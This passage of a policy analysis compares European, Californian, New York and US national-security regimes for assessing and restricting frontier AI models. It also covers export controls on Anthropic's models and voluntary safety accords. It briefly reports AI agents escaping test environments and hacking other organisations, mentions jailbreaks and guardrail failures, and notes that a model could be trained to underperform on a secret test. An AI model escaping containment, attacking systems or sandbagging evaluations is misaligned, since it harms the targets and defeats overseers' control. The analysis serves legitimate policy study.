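The closest European counterpart to the June order is an interim measure, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence available before a full investigation points that way. In his letter, Lutnick relied on foreign military use and alleged no breach of any safety rule. The Commission would have had to identify such a breach, although it could argue that a developer that releases a dangerous model has failed to mitigate its risks.

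Under Anthropic's proposal for the United States, an emergency restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it, whereas the European regulation's article creating interim measures sets no expiry date.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, as it does for every large developer. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written answer, and, on request, show it the documents that support the findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

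These are most of the protections that Anthropic said it lacked in June, but they apply fully only to fines. An interim measure can come before any of them, and a company facing one could initially know little more than Anthropic did. Customers and the public have no right to see the file.

The Act also leaves national security to the EU's member states, so a government that thought a model threatened its security could still act under its own laws, and in secret where those laws allow it.

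### The first investigations, and whether the law covers tests

The Commission's first targets are the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that the office's first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

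Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

An investigation could fail because of an exemption. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

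The exemption has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but it is a poor fit here, even though the Commission could point out that the agents attacked real systems. The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company intended to test outside the laboratory.

The Commission has two stronger arguments. First, the exemption covers a model only until its release, so it does not cover tests of a model already on sale. Second, the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if nothing a developer did during development could count. The lawyers can reply that the duty belongs to developers of models on the market, and that a specific exemption should prevail over one word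 in a general duty. They are probably right about models that the developer never releases.

Whether the exemption applies may therefore depend largely on which models were used in the tests and when each went on sale. If it does apply, the EU can assess a finished product but has little power over the period in which people first learn what a model can do. A separate exemption, for models developed solely for scientific research, is unlikely to help either company, because both build models to sell.

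### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is clearer on this point because it explicitly covers danger from a developer's own use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must occur in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

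A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and who in the company ensures this happens. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and of what outside evaluators did. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular, unpublished summaries of the risks from internal use of its models.

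The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of risk that would block a release. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's legally enforceable. The developer still writes the policy and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.01% of that revenue, whereas the EU's maximum would be 3%.

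Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition is close to the one in Anthropic's proposal for a federal law. Both exclude jailbreaks that have hurt nobody, such as Amazon's.

New York came closer to a law that could stop a release. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments drop the prohibition. The amended act mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must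 report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could override both laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A discussion draft has no legal force, and an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If Congress suspended them without imposing similar duties, developers in the United States could again decide for themselves whether to publish anything.

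| Law | Enforceable from | Training compute that brings a model in | Other triggers | Can a government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations | The Commission can designate a model on other grounds | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
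| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | No |

### Compute, capability and size as triggers

All three laws cover models based on their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of learned parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

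Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. One with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26, over the American threshold. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* also mentions a lower EU threshold of 10^23 for treating a model as general-purpose. Models above only this threshold have lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright.

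California and the EU count training computation slightly differently. California adds any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the original training run. The EU counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, which under the Commission's 2025 guidelines includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer that uses one model to generate training data for another could therefore have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's.

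Lawmakers like compute because it is easy to check and a developer can predict it before training starts. It also used to track capability fairly well, but it may no longer do so. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capability in recent years.

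If Kaplan counted operations the way California does, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic did not have to publish a risk assessment when it released them. If Fable 5 is one of them, Anthropic published its 300-page system card voluntarily. New York's law would exclude the same models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and its rules would cover any of these models that exceeded it.

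Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on them would have misjudged which models the law covered. In practice, regulators have to ask the developer, so the EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic, but the company has little reason to understate them, because it is campaigning for rules that would cover its models and proposes the same threshold as the EU.

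A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model could fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If, for illustration, the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today would require less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Second, cheaper chips would let more developers cross the threshold with models that were no longer remarkable, and each would have to produce paperwork about dangers that older models already posed.

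When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024, he wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 a year later even though it contains a compute threshold. Kaplan's figures support his earlier objection.

Laws could instead measure capability directly, since they exist because of what models can do. The EU already does this formally. The Act requires that a model have "high impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains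 that an alert from the scientific panel can lead to such a designation.

A capability trigger is partly circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing. The developer learns the answer only after paying to train the model, and has a reason to test less rigorously if a high score brings new duties. The US government's threshold for a covered frontier model depends on hacking ability. That threshold is also classified, which is a drawback for a public system.

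Thresholds based on company size avoid some of these problems, because revenue and spending appear in audited accounts and better algorithms do not make them obsolete. But they identify which companies can afford to comply rather than which are building something dangerous. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell would escape California's main duties, however powerful its models were. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a laboratory by counting research spending as well as revenue. Neither test would cover a small team that adapted a freely available model to design viruses.

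Each of these triggers suits a different job. Company size is a good way to decide which developers must test their models routinely, and a law could require them to test every model that is more capable than their last, whatever its training compute. That would have covered the Claude models that Kaplan described. Compute is useful for early warning, because officials can learn of a large training run before it produces a model. The decision to restrict a model should depend on its capabilities and safeguards, since a model trained with little compute can still be dangerous. Regulators also need a power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, to cover dangerous work by small developers, although it helps only if someone notices that work in time.

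The existing laws can change in this direction at different speeds. The Commission can change the EU's thresholds through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can veto. The Act requires the Commission to take account of improvements in algorithms. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

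## The case for a national-security assessment

The laws in Europe, California and New York deal with how a developer manages the risks of its own model. In a national-security assessment, officials start with the adversary, considering who wants the model's abilities, how they might get them and whether the country's defences are ready. Officials can rely on evidence that they never publish. The Trump administration has made its case piecemeal, in an executive order, three letters to Anthropic, and remarks to Congress and reporters.

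### The danger as officials described it

The day after the shutdown, David Sacks wrote on X that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," in a post that Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude* quotes at length. Sacks argued that if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. He added that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, and that the company was responsible for patching any weakness, "big or small".

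The first part of this argument is hard to rebut, because Anthropic itself treated the underlying model as dangerous when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. If the model is that dangerous, a credible report that its safeguards have failed should be treated as an emergency until someone shows otherwise. But Sacks asks too much when he includes small weaknesses. As Mowshowitz replies, every usable language model has them, so someone has to decide which ones are serious.

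Officials also had a reason to care about when models were released. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which would check that the government's own defences were strong enough. The official said other companies' models did not reach that level and so were not national-security threats. On 2 June, Trump had given federal agencies 30 days to act on the defence of their networks, and Anthropic released Fable 5 a week into that period.

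A short delay can be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the same abilities. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders must also write fixes and install them on every machine. An official could therefore reasonably want a model off the market in June and accept its return in July.

The White House may also have had secret evidence. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Unlike Amazon's jailbreak, this would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use, and why it was aimed at foreigners. However, the claim comes from one anonymous source, who did not make clear which organisation was involved or how it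 gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

According to a Politico report summarised by We Got This Covered, a senior White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, had verified Amazon's findings. If so, the government had more evidence than Amazon's own claims. But Anthropic disputed only how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, which is harder to establish than whether it works.

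### Why officials want secrecy and speed

Testing a model cannot reveal everything about the danger it poses. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign military is using an American model to plan an attack on power stations. No outside evaluator could discover this, and publishing it would alert the foreign military that someone was reading its messages. The case for letting officials act on undisclosed evidence is strongest in situations like this.

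The case for a secret threshold is weaker. Trump's executive order classifies the government's test of hacking ability without giving a reason, but there are two plausible reasons. A published threshold could reveal which attacks the government fears it cannot stop. It would also help developers stay just below it, and a developer that knew the test could train a model to do badly on it without making the model less dangerous.

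Both problems come mostly from publishing the test. A government can describe the level of ability that concerns it and keep the questions secret, much as Anthropic publishes its definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 without releasing every test item. If the test is good, a regulator should want developers to stay under the threshold, and secret criteria make that harder. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them.

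The argument for speed rests on an asymmetry. A company can switch a model back on, but nobody can undo a break-in at a hospital. Officials who receive an alarming report must decide whether to leave the model running while they check it. Shutting it down makes sense if:

Chance that the flaw is serious × daily harm if it is > daily cost of the shutdown

Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious flaw would cause $2 billion of damage a day and shutting the model down would cost $100 million a day. The expected damage equals the cost of a shutdown when the chance that the flaw is serious is 5%. If officials put the chance at 10%, they should shut the model down without waiting for proof. But suppose three days of testing lower their estimate to 1%. The expected damage from leaving the model on is then $20 million a day, so a shutdown would cost five times as much as it saves.

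The need for speed therefore justifies a quick order that expires unless the evidence supports it. Lutnick's licence requirement, however, was to last "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a law that would allow fast action without open-ended orders. If a threat were credible and acute, a new agency would carry out an emergency review within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because reviewers would be checking one specific claim against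 results from earlier tests. This would work only if the government had tested the model before release.

### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

The June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was meant to produce such tests. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design them. Officials must create a classified process to measure AI models' hacking abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn its own result.

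The same officials must design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would be covered. The developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. Because this period comes before the partners get the model, the general public might wait much longer than 30 days.

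Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. This does not make the June letter to Anthropic illegal, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role in section 3, acted against Anthropic under export law.

Still, the letter made participation less voluntary. A congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. A developer may decline to take part, but it risks the government stopping it from serving foreign customers.

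Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the order. If so, the standard for that test was unfinished. The deadline for the classified process was 1 August, seven weeks after the shutdown, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in October.

The order has weaknesses even as a security measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that important developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a new target for attackers.

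### The is-informed letter

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters often come before broader, public restrictions. A letter takes effect at once, whereas the bureau would normally have to publish a draft of a new regulation and take comments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said the bureau does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

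Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia.

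The remedy was much broader than the second ground. It covered every foreigner, including British and Canadian users, although the regulation concerns the military intelligence services of a few countries. Mayer Brown acknowledges that public information about the models' hacking abilities gives the stated fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement. Officials could fairly reply that a foreign intelligence service would sign up through a front company in a friendly country, but the same service could recruit an American, whom the order left free to use the models.

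A bigger legal problem is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but not the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the bureau's powers to remote use. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House thought this necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered such services.

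The government has several possible answers. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as goods, and that an advanced model with civilian and military uses is the kind of thing they exist to govern. This argument is strongest for a model's weights, which are plainly technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

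Another answer concerns distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Remote access can then transfer some of the model's abilities, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States do not cover the finished programs that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

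Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that the model's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items, so working instructions for an attack could count. Answers unrelated to controlled items could not, so this argument justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal case for the order then depends on how well the safeguards worked, a technical question that the government never publicly answered. The letter also named the models themselves, and did not identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help to produce.

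### Where China's draft controls differ

China's government proposed its own controls on AI exports in October 2026, but they do not cover remote use. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of prohibited or restricted exports, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions.

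AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would also face controls when they deploy models containing restricted technology overseas, but not when they give foreigners access through a programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which explained that websites and mobile apps would also be exempt, even if they run on controlled models.

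A foreign spy could thus legally use a controlled Chinese model through its website but not install a copy at home. China's draft aims to keep other countries from acquiring its technology, while Lutnick wanted to keep dangerous people from using an American model. If hacking is the worry, remote use matters at least as much as ownership, so exempting it, as China's draft does, would not help. Lutnick was right to look beyond the weights, even if Congress had not given him clear power to control anything else.

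China's procedure was more open in one respect. The government published the draft and took comments until 15 November. However, a consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said exporters had to start registering immediately. American companies have no comparable list. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could create one by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a control on any model that has them.

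### The terms on which the controls ended

In the letter of 26 June that partly restored Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models.

Lutnick based the full lifting on 30 June on three commitments, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to:

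- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

The department may restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, and the second condition is so broad that it could be met at any time.

These terms give the government more than a repaired classifier. They also cover future models, so officials gained a say over products that did not yet exist, even though no statute required the company to consult them. The duty to report malicious activity could be particularly useful because it would give intelligence agencies evidence about attackers that they can't get by testing models. But none of the three commitments sets a measurable standard, such as a share of attacks to block or a deadline to meet, that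 Anthropic could use to show it has done enough.

OpenAI received no such order, but it initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

### How the two kinds of assessment differ

| | Public technical assessment | National-security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much harm could the model do as released? | Who might obtain its abilities, and are defences ready? |
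| Scope | Under Anthropic's proposal: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research | Under Executive Order 14409: hacking |
| Evidence | Tests and trials that others can examine | Classified tests, intelligence and private reports from companies |
| Speed | Weeks or months, with an emergency procedure | Hours, if necessary |
| Usual remedy | Better safeguards or a delayed release | Limits on who may use the model |

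The NSA's test concentrates on hacking, and this narrow scope is a serious weakness. It could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses. Anthropic's closest judgment about Mythos 5 was in biology, and nobody in the administration has cited that judgment as a reason for the June order. The focus makes sense because the NSA knows a lot about hacking, but the government would need someone else to assess the other dangers.

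Restricting who may use a model is more flexible than withdrawing it. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang can produce very different results with the same model, and a technical assessment of the model alone does not distinguish between them. In June, however, the government used nationality to decide who could safely have access. That test would have excluded foreign defenders while admitting American criminals, but in practice it excluded everyone.

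The shutdown also had security drawbacks. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Strict controls can encourage other countries to develop better technology, while generous exports can help adversaries, and CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* suggests there may be no right answer. A security assessment that covers only what an adversary could do with the model will lead to excessive restrictions.

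The two kinds of assessment can be combined. Technical testers could establish what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and officials could add what they know about the people trying to obtain the model. Secret evidence would then be needed only for the questions that require it. The dispute in June was mainly about capability and safeguards, both of which testers could have examined without intelligence about China.

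### Missing reasons and doubtful authority

Critics of the order complain most often that the government gave no reasons for it. Just Security's analysts argued that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publicly explaining the threat and what would remove it. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

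Officials can keep secret evidence from the public without also keeping it from the company that has to fix the problem. The Defense Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so officials could have briefed its cleared staff unless the company had since lost that clearance. The best-known piece of evidence, a report by Amazon, was not a state secret. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask.

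Secrecy also makes it harder to detect when a source has an interest in the outcome. Trump told Axios (2026) that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. Amazon may have acted properly, and as a large investor it stood to lose from the shutdown. Rasser objects that the government accepted a company's private report with no publicly documented independent check. If the NSA did verify the report, officials could have weakened this objection by publishing a short statement of what the agency tested and found.

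Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, challenged the government's legal authority in court on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that remote access was not an export. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In February, the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in a case where that doctrine was central.

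Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the government may treat remote use of a model as an export, so the Commerce Department can use the same theory again. If it lifts each order within a few weeks, it may never have to defend the theory in court.

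The government might have won. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned in June against assuming that judges would reject the order, because they give the government considerable leeway on national security. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Both assessments came within days of the shutdown, before Legion had filed its arguments.

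### The supply-chain designation and the question of motive

Suspicion about the government's motives comes from a dispute over military contracts. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

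On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The department formally designated it one on 3 March.

A federal judge ruled on 27 August that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". The government's reasoning was all in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had claimed that Anthropic could secretly interfere with its models after the military installed them. In court, it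 backed away from this claim and conceded that the models were no riskier than any other company's. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based on the company's criticism in the press.

The judge also found that officials should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because they had shown no urgency. Hegseth's conduct suggested that he did not fear sabotage, since days earlier he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models, on the ground that they were essential to national security.

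The ruling does not cover the June order, which came from a different department. One of Anthropic's own investors raised the alarm, and the model was already in public use, so officials had a better claim to urgency than in the case the court decided. They also asked OpenAI to restrict a model two weeks later, which suggests they were not only trying to punish Anthropic.

Other evidence points the other way. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. When asked whether he saw the company or Amodei as a threat to national security, Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," and said that Amodei had since responded quickly and responsibly. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) attributes the June clash partly to personality differences. By September, the commerce secretary was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side".

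This suggests that officials treated the company's attitude as evidence of danger, though it doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation. They had some reason to, since a developer that refuses to fix a serious fault is a greater risk than one that fixes it overnight. But a company can also lose officials' trust by criticising them, and outsiders who see neither the evidence nor the reasons cannot tell which has happened. A judge could tell in the supply-chain case because the government had to hand over its record, which it never had to do for the June order.

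## The case for leaving assessment to the developers

A public assessment and a national-security review both require a government decision before a finished model reaches its users. President Trump would rather leave that decision to the companies. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters at the White House, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Sacks agrees that safety is the developers' job, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he suggests that fears of AI harming people are "becoming a panic". But people who take the dangers seriously can also want developers to do the assessing.

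### Knowledge, speed and the cost of delay

Developers know their own models best. They hold the weights, the training records and the logs of how people use a model. They can also build versions that nobody else has. Anthropic, for example, ran many of its tests in June on a version without the usual refusals. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Trump making a rougher version of this argument, that it is "very hard" for someone to come in and get into the models because of their complexity.

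Laws about AI also become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that the principles and proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force had already been "rendered obsolete". A developer can adjust in weeks. Anthropic revised its safety policy twice in the early summer of 2026, whereas California's definition of a frontier model will stay the same until the legislature passes another law.

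Requiring government approval also delays useful models. During the June shutdown, organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software lost access to it for two weeks. Even competent and honest officials have a reason to be too slow. An official who approves a dangerous model can expect blame, but few people will blame an official for a break-in that a delayed model would have prevented, because nobody can tell which break-ins those are.

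These are strong reasons for developers to run the tests, as they would under Anthropic's proposed statute. The case for giving developers the final say is weaker, because the company that knows the most about a model usually has the most to gain from releasing it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks objects mainly that Amodei's November plan for federal legislation would entrench the largest companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

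The cost of assessment supports part of this case. If a full assessment cost $10 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. A company that had to assess 50 custom models separately would pay $500 million.

The best reply is that Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers. At the same hypothetical price, a developer above the framework's $500 million revenue threshold would pay less than 2% of its revenue for one assessment.

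Sacks was not reassured, and in October he complained about an Anthropic-written bill circulating in Congress, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but he expected its threshold of 10^25 operations to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right about a threshold based on computing alone. But if the bill also has the June framework's size test, most startups would stay outside it however much computing they used.

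AI safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. This is true, but it is also an argument against exempting small developers, because the exemption leaves their models unassessed. Removing it would impose the costs Sacks describes.

Amodei's biggest rivals have also supported him. Within hours of his September call for oversight, Altman agreed with it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction. That makes it hard to see the plan as an attempt to hurt their companies, though they could all still gain from rules that kept newcomers out.

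People who distrust the companies' motives don't have to favour self-regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. If large companies bend rules in their favour by lobbying legislatures, they can do so more easily by writing the rules themselves.

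### The White House Accord and its four layers

The administration's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Musk's company SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

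- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
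- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a software update stops a classifier from blocking some requests about dangerous viruses. The staff who run the classifier should notice. If they don't, the internal team and then the auditor have a chance to find the fault, and the board committee can overrule managers who would rather not delay a product to fix it. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility within a company in a similar way.

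The accord has some advantages over existing law. It covers training as well as release, while the EU's research exemption may leave a gap in its coverage of training. It also calls for an outside auditor, whereas California only requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. However, the Associated Press points out that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

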